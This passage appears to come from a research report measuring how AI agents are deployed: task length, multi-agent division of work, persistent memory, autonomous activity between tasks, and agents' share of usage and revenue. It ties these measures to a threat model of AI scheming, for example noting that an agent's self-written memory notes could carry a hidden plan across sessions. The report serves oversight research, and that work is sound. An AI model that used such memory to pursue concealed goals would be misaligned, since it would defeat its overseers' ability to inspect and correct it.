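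Together, these tests suggest that stronger models will need teams less for quality, although teams may remain worthwhile for speed. Continued use of teams would hardly support the case for modular deployment, since a lone agent and a lead agent with helpers are both unified. Because the tests mostly compare agents with other agents, they would be of little use to a customer choosing between an agent and a well-built fixed workflow with staff who check the results.

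### What a measure of unity would record

Someone with access to a system's logs could record at least three parts of unity: the longest chain of dependent work under one goal, the state that agents pass to one another, and who sets the subgoals.

Wu and colleagues supply a starting point for measuring the chain. They count an agent's tool calls as steps and calculate

total work = lead agent's steps + all subagents' steps

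longest chain = lead agent's steps + the steps of the slowest subagent in each round of delegation

speedup = total work ÷ longest chain

Three hypothetical systems, each taking 3,000 steps in total, show why the chain is more informative than the total. The first is a coding agent that works alone for all 3,000 steps. The second is a lead agent that takes 200 steps and sends out seven subagents once, each for 400 steps. The third is a support pipeline that handles 1,000 customer messages in three steps each.

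| System | Total work | Longest chain | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| Lead agent with seven subagents | 3,000 | 600 | 5 |
| Support pipeline | 3,000 | 3 | 1,000 |

The formula can't yet measure unity because it links steps in the order agents took them, even when a step didn't depend on the one before. An agent that answered the 1,000 messages one after another would get a chain of 3,000 steps, although the messages are unrelated. A better version would link two steps only if the later one used the result of the earlier one, much as METR declines to count a batch of independent problems as one long task. It would also measure the chain by how long the work would take a human, because a single tool call can be trivial or complete an hour's work.

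The number of agents is a poor measure of how a long job is divided. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as lead agents, records both the average number of subagents running at once and the time saved by running them in parallel. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

A useful record of the state that agents pass along would show whether any single agent had the overall goal, the current plan and the main results in its context, and how much of these each helper received. Message counts alone aren't enough. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, communication overhead relative to a single agent was similar for teams with a lead agent (285%) and leaderless teams (263%), even though only the former had an agent in charge of the whole task.

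The amount of context one agent gives another varies a good deal. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend giving a fresh subagent a limited question and selected evidence, without the main agent's history. When Cognition's small model consults a larger one, the larger one gets a copy of the entire conversation. A record of what agents share would have to include files too, because Zhang's restarted agent lost its conversation but could still find its earlier work in the program it was building.

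The remaining part is who sets the subgoals. Analysts could label each piece of work by whether a person, fixed software, a lead agent or another agent defined it, and weight the labels by the amount of work. One small firm has published something close to this. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) reports that in the first week of November 2026, turns started by messages from other agents accounted for 57% of the firm's spending on Claude, and turns started by people accounted for about 20%.

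Starting a turn is different from setting a goal, though. Some of SoluTerminal's agents used to message one another to ask for time on shared machines, until the firm replaced those requests with a simple software lock. That change could lower the 57% without giving people any more say over the agents' goals.

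## Do deployed agents keep memory from one session to the next?

An agent needs persistent memory to resume last week's work. ChatGPT, Claude and the leading coding agents now all offer some form of it, often on by default. OpenAI and Anthropic publish who can use these features, but not how many people or agents use them.

### What each kind of memory can carry

During a session, an agent works from its context, which holds the goal and a record of the work so far. Anthropic says every new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context. When a session fills the context, the software replaces the conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The summary can preserve a goal through a very long session, but it may omit an instruction that the user gave only in conversation.

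Chat products also store facts about their users. The examples in OpenAI's *Dreaming* include a user's camera equipment, a vegetarian diet and a trip to Singapore, which ChatGPT rewrites in the past tense once the trip is over. Most of these memories are preferences and background. Some concern long-running projects and can include the user's goals, but storing a goal doesn't make ChatGPT start working on it.

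Coding agents can write notes for themselves. Claude Code's "auto memory" stores four types of notes: facts about the user, corrections the user has made, pointers to outside information, and "project" notes about ongoing work, deadlines and decisions. Users write a separate file of standing instructions, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with rules such as how to run the tests. They can also write skills for particular jobs.

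| Kind of memory | Who usually writes it | Available in a new session? | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session context | User, agent and tools | No | The goal and the working state |
| Summary of a long session | The model | No | The goal and a shortened record |
| Stored user facts | The chat product | Yes | Mostly preferences, sometimes a user's project |
| The agent's own notes | The agent | Yes | Preferences, but also a goal or plan |
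| Standing instructions and skills | People | Yes | Mostly rules and procedure |

The agent's own notes matter most for the argument about scheming, because the agent chooses what goes into them. In the earlier example, an engineer's coding agent spends a day replacing an outdated library. With auto memory on, the agent might record that the old library has to be gone by Friday. It probably wouldn't list the files it had changed, since Claude skips anything it can work out from the code. In the next session, the agent would recover the goal from the note and much of the working state from the code.

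At the start of each conversation, Claude Code loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (about 4,000 words of English) of its main memory file, which is enough room for a plan, and Claude can open further files when it needs them. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files until Claude or the user removes them, so an investigator might find a strange note but no record of the session that produced it.

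On the other hand, the notes are plain text that the user can open, edit or delete, so a model that stored a hidden plan there would risk someone reading it. Carlsmith's argument about separate copies also implies that a model wouldn't need the file to keep a goal it had acquired in training.

### When the main products gained memory

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and had extended it to free users, subscribers and businesses by September, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024, later updated). At first, ChatGPT mostly saved what users told it to remember. In April 2025 it began to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, and free users got a lighter version that June. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new system that compiles memories in the background.

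Claude's chat app gained memory in September 2025, when Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* announced it for business customers. Anthropic extended it to all users in March 2026, according to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*, a guide from Syracuse University. Later that year the company connected this memory to Cowork, its agent for office tasks, so facts saved to personalise chats can now shape the agent's work. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives examples, including a user's priorities for the quarter and the status of their projects, which Cowork has as soon as it receives a task.

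Claude Code users originally had to write down anything they wanted it to remember, or have it generate a file of instructions. When Anthropic introduced auto memory, it was on by default, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now remembers your fixes, your preferences, and your project quirks*. OpenAI was more cautious with Codex, which got memory in the April 2026 desktop update. Help Net Security's *Codex can now operate between apps. Where are the boundaries?* (2026) reports that large organisations and users in the EU and UK had to wait for it. In May, memory was still off by default, according to OpenAI's *Memories*, which says it stores preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls. These are more about how to do the work than Claude Code's notes on deadlines and unfinished work.

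| Product | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user opts out; the newest version is off in regulated workspaces | Users and workspace administrators |
| Claude chat, and Cowork in the cloud | On for individual plans; varies for organisations | Users, within limits that owners set |
| Claude Code | On in local sessions, usually off in self-hosted ones | Users, for all projects or a single one |
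| Codex (May 2026) | Off | Users, with a separate choice for each thread |

OpenAI also offers Computer History, a Mac feature that turns a person's activity across apps and websites into memories for ChatGPT and Codex. 9to5Mac reports that it is off by default and that business administrators must allow it before staff can turn it on.

### Limiting and erasing it

ChatGPT users can turn memory off, but removing one fact completely takes several steps. To make ChatGPT forget an illness, for example, a user must delete the saved memory and the chat that mentioned it, then remove the fact from any stored files or connected apps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that deleting the chat alone may leave the saved memory in place, and that the "Don't mention this again" option deletes nothing. The summary that users can inspect doesn't necessarily include every detail ChatGPT can draw on, so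 it is a weaker basis for an audit than Claude's list of topics, which Anthropic describes as complete.

In a ChatGPT Business workspace, an owner who turns memory off also deletes members' saved memories, according to OpenAI. Under the August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory was off by default for organisations, and an owner who turned it off likewise permanently deleted everyone's entries. By late November Anthropic had changed both rules. Memory is now on by default for members of most organisations created since 31 October, though in older ones each member must still turn it on. When an owner turns memory off, Claude stops using the entries but keeps them, and can use them again if the owner turns it back on. While memory is off, members can't view or delete their entries in their settings.

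Both changes make memory more persistent, although Anthropic also added a way to turn it off for a single chat. Neither shows what agents use memory for, since a company that only wanted Claude to know its staff's job titles would have the same settings as one that used Cowork to run a project for six months.

### How much do people use it?

OpenAI describes applying memory to "hundreds of millions of users" over several years. That figure reflects the size of ChatGPT's audience, not how many people leave memory on or how often a stored fact affects an answer. Anthropic doesn't publish those numbers for Claude, Cowork or Claude Code either, so public information shows only where memory is available.

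The number of accounts with memory switched on would be a poor measure. It would jump whenever a company changed a default, just as the number of actions taken without human approval must have jumped when Anthropic made auto mode standard. It would also count an account that remembers a user's diet the same as one that remembers a plan. A much better measure would be the share of agent sessions that use a note the agent wrote earlier about unfinished work. Claude Code already displays a message such as "Recalled 2 memories" when it reads its notes, so the software can detect at least part of the information this measure requires.

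The nearest published proxy for memory between sessions is the use of skills in Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly active users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. In the final week, the share was 25.7% among individual users, 30.4% among organisational users and 96.2% among OpenAI's own staff.

A Codex skill is a folder with a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material. Suppose a sales team writes a skill for its monthly report, covering which database to query, which charts to draw and how to word the summary. The agent follows the same steps in July as in June, but the skill gives it no record of what it found in June, what it meant to investigate next or why it chose one explanation over another. Using a skill therefore shows that someone has stored a procedure, not that the agent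 has remembered anything.

The measure also counts preinstalled skills, such as image generation, and skills that OpenAI distributes for handling PDFs or Google Drive documents, so a person who made one picture in a week could be in the 26.6%. Johnston and colleagues report that the growth came especially from plugins, which are installable packages of skills and software, and from custom skills, which hold things like a team's writing standards. But the figures don't separate custom skills that people wrote from those that an agent drafted, and a skill that an agent wrote for its own later use would be much closer to memory.

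Wider use of skills doesn't clearly favour either form of deployment. The standard instructions in a skill make it easier to split work into small, repeatable jobs, as Drexler would expect. They also save people from explaining the background each time, which makes it easier to give an agent an entire large job.

### Do agents act when nobody is asking?

Memory lets an agent resume a goal, but something still has to start the next session. In *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, Presgraves (2026) tried to measure whether AI products do anything between tasks. Presgraves points out that METR's time horizons measure how much a model can do once someone instructs it, not whether it would act without instructions.

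The scale rates a product from 0 to 5 on seven traits, including persistence over time and goal formation. It rates periods when a user has engaged the product separately from idle periods. Scheduled activity scores a 2, and a response to an outside event that is adapted to the context scores a 3. To score a 4, the product must do something on its own, without a prompt, scheduled trigger or outside event.

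| Product | Average when engaged | Average when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Five of the six systems were less active when idle, most of them much less. The three task agents (Hermes, Manus and Claude Code) acted between tasks only on a schedule, such as Hermes's nightly self-improvement cycle. The sixth system, Airi, is a companion program built by Presgraves, who was also the only rater. Its high idle scores depend on treating its internal timer only as a supply of computing time. A rater who considered the timer a schedule would cap the affected scores at 2.

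That disputed distinction covers the case that matters most here. A clock might wake an agent at seven each morning to do the next item on a list the agent wrote itself. The agent could pursue one goal for months, yet a rater might score it 2 or 4 on the scale depending on how they interpret the clock's role. For judging whether agents carry goals forward, who wrote the list matters more than what wakes the agent.

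The low scores are also weak evidence about deployment. Presgraves rated the other five products provisionally, from documentation and product behaviour as of May 2026, so the scores describe what the products offered rather than what customers' agents did. Some scores are now out of date. Claude Code got a 1 for persistence when engaged, the level for a system that keeps context only within one session, but Anthropic now documents an auto memory feature. Raising that score to 3 would lift the engaged average from 2.29 to 2.57. The idle average would stay the same, because saved notes don't cause an agent to start work.

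Newer products may narrow the gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (June 2026) describes a version of Claude that joins a team's Slack channels, remembers relevant information from them and can plan tasks to complete later. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* reports that Claude Tag follows conversations and flags updates without being prompted. On Presgraves's scale, that would probably count as responding to events, a level above any score Claude Code received when idle.

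Few studies have directly observed always-on agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six of them for two weeks in early 2026 while twenty researchers used them and tried to make them fail. The agents used OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, messaging and memory files. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could edit its long-term memory and operating instructions.

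The agents could start work without a person by scheduling tasks for particular times. The software also woke them, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist that they could rewrite. An agent trying to set up an email account could have put the remaining steps on the checklist and worked through them overnight. At the default rate, the software would have woken each agent 672 times in two weeks.

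People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents tended to ask for detailed instructions, including one whose owner had told it to act autonomously. Shapira and colleagues found that producing autonomous behaviour was rather like ordinary programming with the instructions written in English, so the agents' persistent goals came from their owners.

Technical faults explain some of this. Both mechanisms were buggy and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the agents had well below 672 opportunities to act. The researchers upgraded the software on 10 February, partway through the study, and still didn't see the agents organise their own work this way without explicit instructions. But the sample was small and unusual, with six agents under deliberate attack, and current models are considerably more capable than the two in the study. A repeat with newer models could count how often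 a scheduled wake-up leads to work that the agent, rather than its owner, put on the list.

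## What share of AI use and revenue comes from agents?

How long agents work and what they remember matter little to AI deployment as a whole if hardly anyone uses them. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of people with individual OpenAI accounts were using Codex, the company's agent, yet it produced 16.5% of the output tokens (the units of text a model generates) on those accounts. Either figure could fairly be quoted as the share of AI use that comes from agents.

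Agents' share of revenue is even less settled. Anthropic's total revenue is now public to the nearest million dollars, but unofficial estimates of Claude Code's share range from about 8% to 60%.

### Counting users and counting tokens

Johnston and colleagues calculated both shares for three groups of OpenAI users over the 28 days to 11 June. They counted anyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in that period as an active user, and calculated the token share across the two products combined.

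| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens | Minimum ratio of tokens per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% | about 20 |
| Organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% | about 8 |
| OpenAI staff | nearly all | 99.8% | – |

The last column compares people who used Codex with people who used only ChatGPT. If u is the share of users on Codex and s is Codex's share of the tokens, then

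ratio ≥ (s ÷ u) ÷ ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − u))

For individual accounts, s is 0.165 and u is at most 0.01, which gives 16.5 ÷ 0.843, or about 20. The average Codex user generated at least about 20 times as many tokens as the average person who used only ChatGPT. The true ratio is higher, because u was below 1% (at 0.5% the ratio would be about 39) and because the formula counts all ChatGPT tokens as coming from people who never used Codex. There is no useful ratio for OpenAI's staff, since almost nobody there used only ChatGPT.

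Moving someone to Codex wouldn't necessarily multiply their output by 20, because people who already used AI heavily were probably the first to try it. Johnston and colleagues attribute Codex's large token share both to this selection and to the bigger jobs an agent can take on.

A third way of counting gives each person equal weight. Averaged across engineers on organisational accounts, Codex's share of each person's tokens was 26.8%, but Codex produced 88.3% of their combined tokens. Among legal staff the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%. An invented team of ten engineers shows how such a gap can arise. Nine use only ChatGPT and generate 1,000 tokens each, while the tenth uses only Codex and generates 81,000. The average engineer's Codex share is 10%, but Codex produces 90% of the team's tokens.

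The average better shows how most engineers work, but the total better shows where AI systems do most of their work, which is more relevant to the scheming argument. The total is still a rough measure of work, because an agent that fails at a repair five times generates more tokens than one that succeeds on the first try.

Like the run times for Claude Code, these percentages leave out pipelines that call a model through the API. If such pipelines processed ten times as many tokens as ChatGPT and Codex combined, Codex's share would still be 16.5% on individual accounts and 63.3% on organisational ones. The data are good evidence that agents are replacing chat in some workplaces, but they provide almost no evidence on whether agents are gaining on modular deployment, which is the comparison that matters here.

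### What a product's name leaves out

Not all Codex use is agent work. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns called at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. About two in five Codex turns used no tool, so they involved no agent work in the strict sense. Some were probably questions about code or discussions of a plan.

ChatGPT has a lower rate of tool-using turns than Codex but far more users, so most tool-using turns on individual accounts may well have happened in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's researchers label conversational. If every individual user used ChatGPT and 1% also used Codex, the average Codex user would have to take about 36 times as many turns in Codex as the average user took in ChatGPT for the two products to have the same number of tool-using turns (0.219 ÷ 0.603 × 100 ≈ 36). This is a rough estimate because tool-call rates may differ between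 individual and organisational accounts.

Tool calls aren't a very good test either. A ChatGPT turn that looks up tomorrow's weather counts the same as a Codex turn that runs 300 commands. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that tool use is an imperfect proxy and that some agent workflows need few tools. Counting turns with several tool calls, each chosen based on the previous result, would match the definition of an agent much more closely.

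Product labels are also becoming less stable. Anthropic began merging its office agent, Cowork, with the Claude chat app in September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A user can now ask a simple question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. Once the merger is complete, the number of people using the combined app will not show how many use an agent. ChatGPT Work creates a similar problem. OpenAI describes it, alongside Codex, as a product that can use tools and create files. If OpenAI counts ChatGPT Work's tokens as ChatGPT's, Codex's share understates agent use.

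Companies also have a commercial reason to apply the word "agentic" broadly. Anthropic's filing calls the Claude Platform, on which customers build their own products, an "agentic development environment". A retailer could use the platform for a support pipeline that sorts messages one at a time. An analyst who took the label literally would count highly modular systems like this one as agents.

### How fast is the share rising?

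OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) summarises two studies of business customers, including Enterprise Signals. By June, Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT tokens. This is almost the same as the 63.3% that Johnston and colleagues found for organisational accounts, but it's hardly an independent check, because both figures come from OpenAI and presumably cover many of the same customers.

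Codex's share at the typical firm may be well below the overall 64%, because the firms that use the most tokens per user probably also rely most on Codex and pull the overall share up. In January, the top tenth of OpenAI's enterprise customers by output tokens per active user generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as firms near the middle. In June, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many. These may not be the same firms, since OpenAI redoes the ranking every month.

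Growth rates by department make the change look larger than it is. Between February and the August report, the number of weekly enterprise Codex users grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. But legal work started with almost no users, and even in June, Codex produced only 1.9% of the average legal user's tokens in the firms that Johnston and colleagues could examine by job title.

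A low share can rise quickly, as it did among OpenAI's own staff. In the second half of 2025, their use resembled that of outside organisations in mid-2026, with engineers well ahead of everyone else. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share was near zero in January 2026, about 20% in early April, and 75% within a month after that. This happened during an internal campaign with training sessions, at a company whose staff have no usage limits and know the product unusually well. A law firm that pays for every token could take years to make the same change, or decide not to.

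Spending inside OpenAI has risen faster still. Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently been doubling about monthly. The estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change partway through, so the recent rate depends on where the fit places the change.

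That choice matters because spending grew unevenly. Willison describes OpenAI's chart of daily spending by the median researcher as near zero in February, about $50 in April and about $150 in June. Spending then stayed almost flat into July before rising to roughly $600 by late August. From April to late August it doubled every five or six weeks on average, but about half of those doublings came in the last month or so. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the surge may partly be a one-time response to a better model.

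These are also list prices, what an outside customer would pay through the API. If researchers switched to a model that cost twice as much per token, the measured value of their use would double even if they did no extra work. The median is also a poor guide to the total. OpenAI put the 90th-percentile researcher at over $7,000 a day in mid-August, more than 11 times the median.

Measuring by hours gives a different share again. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each human workday, up from less than one before June. Agents therefore accounted for about three-quarters of all hours worked, but this counts an hour of agent run time the same as an hour of a person's time, and the two probably shouldn't be weighted equally.

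Agent use across the whole economy can't keep doubling every month for long. That rate would multiply use by about 4,100 in a year, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A single research group can grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of its company's chips, but most customers can't do this.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. If agent use and all other use both double, agents' share stays the same even though they do twice as much work. A flat share would therefore be weak evidence that agents had stalled, so it needs to be reported with an absolute count of agent use.

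Amplifying's *OpenAI Codex* counts 5.1 million code contributions that it could attribute to Codex by 9 June 2026 on the public parts of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The true number is higher, since much code is private and some contributions don't show who or what wrote them. Amplifying warns that some of its counts can swing by 30% to 40% between measurements, so a 25% rise from one month to the next could be noise. Contributions also range in size from one corrected spelling to a new program.

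### What is public about revenue

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as companies must before selling shares to the public. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, the filing reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion.

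| Figure for Anthropic | Amount | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.585 billion | Annual accounts in the filing, which auditors normally check |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | Interim accounts in the filing, normally unaudited |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | Interim accounts in the filing, normally unaudited |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8–16.9 billion | Press report, and an outside calculation from the filing |
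| Annualised revenue, late May 2026 | over $47 billion | Company statement |
| Annualised Claude Code revenue, February 2026 | $2.5 billion | Secondary reports |

Press reports of Anthropic's total revenue have closely matched its filing. In August, Fortune (2026) ran a Bloomberg report, based on leaked documents, that second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, which the filing confirmed. For the third quarter, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion. The filing gives that quarter's revenue only as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, from which *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates about $16.9 billion. Rounding in the "86" is enough to explain the difference.

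Annualised revenue, or run-rate, needs more care. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whom Willison (2026) quotes, gave Anthropic's method on the word of an unnamed source:

run-rate = 13 × usage sales in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription sales

The run-rate is what a company would earn in a year if every month matched the latest one. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's run-rate had passed $47 billion in late May, or $11.75 billion a quarter. That is very close to its actual second-quarter revenue, as expected for a run-rate based on a 28-day period near the middle of the quarter. But Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to the end of June was $19.7 billion. Comparing one company's run-rate with another's revenue for the past year could therefore make the first company look more than twice as large as it should.

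Agents make the run-rate especially volatile because customers pay for much of the agents' work by usage. If a bank spends $1 million in one month on agents to rewrite an old program, it adds $13 million to the run-rate, even if it never buys such work again.

Revenue totals also depend on how a company books sales made through other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic books these sales gross, counting the customer's full payment as revenue and the marketplace's cut as a cost. A company that books them net counts only what it keeps. If half of Anthropic's sales went through marketplaces that kept 20% (an invented figure), booking those sales net would lower its revenue by 10%.

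Deducting marketplace fees from revenue can change the agent share as well as the total. If a company sells $50 of agent use directly and $50 of ordinary model calls through a marketplace that keeps $10, agents bring in 50% of gross revenue and about 56% of net revenue for the same usage.

### How much of that revenue comes from agents?

The company-wide totals don't separate agents from other uses. Rijo describes the revenue as coming from metered use and subscriptions, either of which can include agents. A metered customer may run one agent all day or a million one-line classifications, and a subscriber may spend the month in Claude Code or in ordinary chat.

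PitchBook (2026) puts annual recurring revenue from Claude Code alone at $2.5 billion. The investment site inter.capital dates that figure to February 2026 and says the product had passed $1 billion the previous November. Neither figure is audited, and both are now old for such a fast-growing company.

Estimates of Claude Code's share vary widely. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* puts it at about 8% of Anthropic's run-rate in April. The note appears to divide the same $2.5 billion by a total of about $30 billion, so it probably compares Claude Code's run-rate in February with Anthropic's in April. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's run-rate more than tripled between February and late May, which puts the February total below about $16 billion. Claude Code's share in February would therefore have been at least 16%.

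AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, also anonymous, reports a much higher share of 50% to 60%. Half of a $47 billion run-rate would be more than nine times Claude Code's February figure, only about three months later. This is very hard to believe unless the estimate also includes other spending by programmers. Neither estimate deserves much weight, but we can identify and correct the mistake in the 8% figure.

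Even an exact revenue figure for Claude Code would leave out agents that other companies sell. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can run on Claude. When it does, the programmer pays Cursor, and Cursor pays Anthropic for use of the API. Adding Cursor's revenue to Anthropic's would therefore count some of the same money twice. An estimate that avoids this would count what final customers pay for agents and leave out what sellers pay one another.

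Falling prices tend to increase use but reduce the revenue from each task. Anthropic states in the filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers would have to run two-thirds more tasks to keep spending the same amount. If agents got cheaper faster than other uses, their share of revenue could fall while their share of the work rose.

The filing suggests that heavy spending on agents is still concentrated in programming. People on Claude's enterprise plan who don't code spend an average of less than $75 a month, while OpenAI's median researcher was using over $600 a day at list prices by August. The OpenAI figure is an internal valuation rather than actual spending, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. Anthropic also says adoption of Cowork outpaced that of Claude Code at the same point after release. That comparison covers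 only the speed of adoption, and the low monthly average suggests that most office workers are not yet giving agents large amounts of work.

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them replaced a pipeline with agents, or agents with a pipeline, agents' share of its revenue could move by several percentage points. Customers can also switch suppliers, so a fall in Claude Code's revenue might only mean that programmers had moved to Codex without changing how they worked. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to stronger competition and dissatisfaction with some of its models.

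### A rising share can come from short jobs

An agent share combines the number of jobs with their size. Let N be the number of agent jobs, L the average tokens per job, and C the tokens from everything else. Then

agent share of tokens = (N × L) ÷ (N × L + C)

A company with 1,000 agent jobs of 1,000 tokens each, and 4 million tokens of other use, has an agent share of 20%. If other use stays the same, the share reaches 50% when there are four times as many jobs of the same size, the same number of jobs at four times the size, or eight times as many jobs at half the size. In the last case, the share rises by the same amount even though agents are doing shorter jobs than before.

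OpenAI acknowledges that its 64% figure reflects both how often people use Codex and how much each task produces. The sizes of customers' requests suggest that both have grown, at least on individual accounts. But half of all Claude Code turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so an agent can become very popular while most of what it does is brief. Revenue also doesn't distinguish many short tasks from a few long ones, because a thousand small repairs can cost as much as one large migration.

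The agent share also doesn't depend on which agent holds the goal. A firm that starts sending the same jobs to a team of agents may use several times as many tokens, which raises its agent share even if it gets no more done. A script that starts a new Codex session for each of 1,000 files would also add to Codex's tokens, although that is modular deployment.

Agents' share of tokens is an upper limit on the share from unified long-horizon agents, because those are a subset of all agents. On individual accounts in June, that limit was Codex's 16.5% plus the share from any agent work people did in ChatGPT. Among OpenAI's own staff, the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

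## Which of these measures can an outsider follow?

Task length in tests is the only measure for which outsiders keep a continuing public record. Most information about how people use agents comes from companies that chose to publish it and may not do so again. The main exception is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers made public, from more than 700 projects on GitHub. Others can apply the same method to later sessions.

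The table ranks the measures by how well an outsider could keep a series going without a company's help.

| Measure, in rank order | Best public source | How often it appears | Who controls release | Can an outsider repeat it? | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task length in tests | METR's time horizons | With some model releases | METR | Yes, for public models, at high cost | Tidy tasks that a program can score |
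| 2. Run time per turn | Baumann and colleagues | April and September 2026 | The researchers | Yes | Early adopters working on open-source code |
| 3. Division of work among agents | Baumann and colleagues | April and September 2026 | The researchers | Yes, where the agent saves its subagents' transcripts | Covers only coding |
| 4. Steps between human checks | Baumann and colleagues for coding, Pan and colleagues for other work | Two releases, and one survey in 2025 | The researchers | Yes | Misses review outside the session; the survey drew on professional networks |
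| 5. Task length in real use | OpenAI's study of Codex requests | Once, for December to May | OpenAI | Only on public sessions | Counts users who sent at least one large request |
| 6. Agents' share of use | OpenAI's token shares | Occasionally | OpenAI | No, though outsiders can count agent activity in public code | Leaves out pipelines that use the API |
| 7. Persistent memory | Product documentation | When a product changes | The companies | Yes for availability, no for use | Counts a feature whether or not anyone uses it |
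| 8. Agents' share of revenue | Anthropic's filing, for total revenue only | No regular figure for agents | The companies | No | Estimates mix different dates and products |

Task length in tests is the easiest measure for an outsider to follow, because anyone who can pay for a public model can test it. AI companies give METR access and tokens, which lowers its costs, but another group could buy most of what it needs. Producing the tasks is harder. One skilled person would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to attempt a hundred 40-hour tasks once each.

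The next three measures all depend on *SWE-chat*, so they share its biases. Its sessions come from an open-source logging tool made by a company called Entire.io. If the company closed or developers stopped using the tool, all three measures would lose their main source of data.

An outsider could also run a classifier like OpenAI's on the requests in those sessions and report what share of *all* requests would take a person over eight hours. The size of real tasks is therefore easier to follow than agents' share of use, because no public sample contains both agent work and all other AI use. Revenue is the hardest to follow because an agent's actions leave no public trace of who paid for them.

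### What even the companies cannot see

AI companies can observe their own products in detail, but they know much less about what customers build with their models. Because Anthropic can't reliably link those customers' API requests into sessions, its February 2026 study examined 998,481 tool calls one at a time. If an insurer sends a claim through twelve separate components that each call one tool, and an engineer's agent makes twelve tool calls toward a single goal, Anthropic would see twelve tool calls in each case and couldn't reliably reassemble either job. So the company can't readily measure the difference between modular deployment and a unified agent among its API customers.

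A company could link requests from the same job by matching their opening text, since a request in the middle of a job normally includes the conversation so far. This should work for a simple agent, but it would miss the connection when the software replaced a long conversation with a summary, or when a lead agent started a subagent with a fresh context. It could also link unrelated work, for example if a support pipeline sends the same long instructions with each of 10,000 customers' messages. And if a firm plans a job with one company's model and checks the result with another's, neither company has the whole record.

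Sampling individual tool calls also gives more weight to long jobs. If 90 support jobs make three calls each and one coding job makes 300, the coding job makes up 53% of the 570 calls. In a random sample of calls, coding would look like about half of what agents do, although it is one job in 91. Anthropic acknowledges this bias, which affects its finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of tool calls on the API.

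Human review is equally hard to observe. Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls had a person in the loop in some way. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, for example when the human text in a transcript was only material for the agent to analyse. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's staff may review the agent's output later, in software that Anthropic can't observe, and counting those reviews would raise the figure by an unknown amount.

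Anthropic's privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the underlying data themselves and required them to exclude any group of similar actions that came from too few customers. If only three firms had built a new kind of agent that ran for weeks, the published results might not include it.

### Sessions that developers publish

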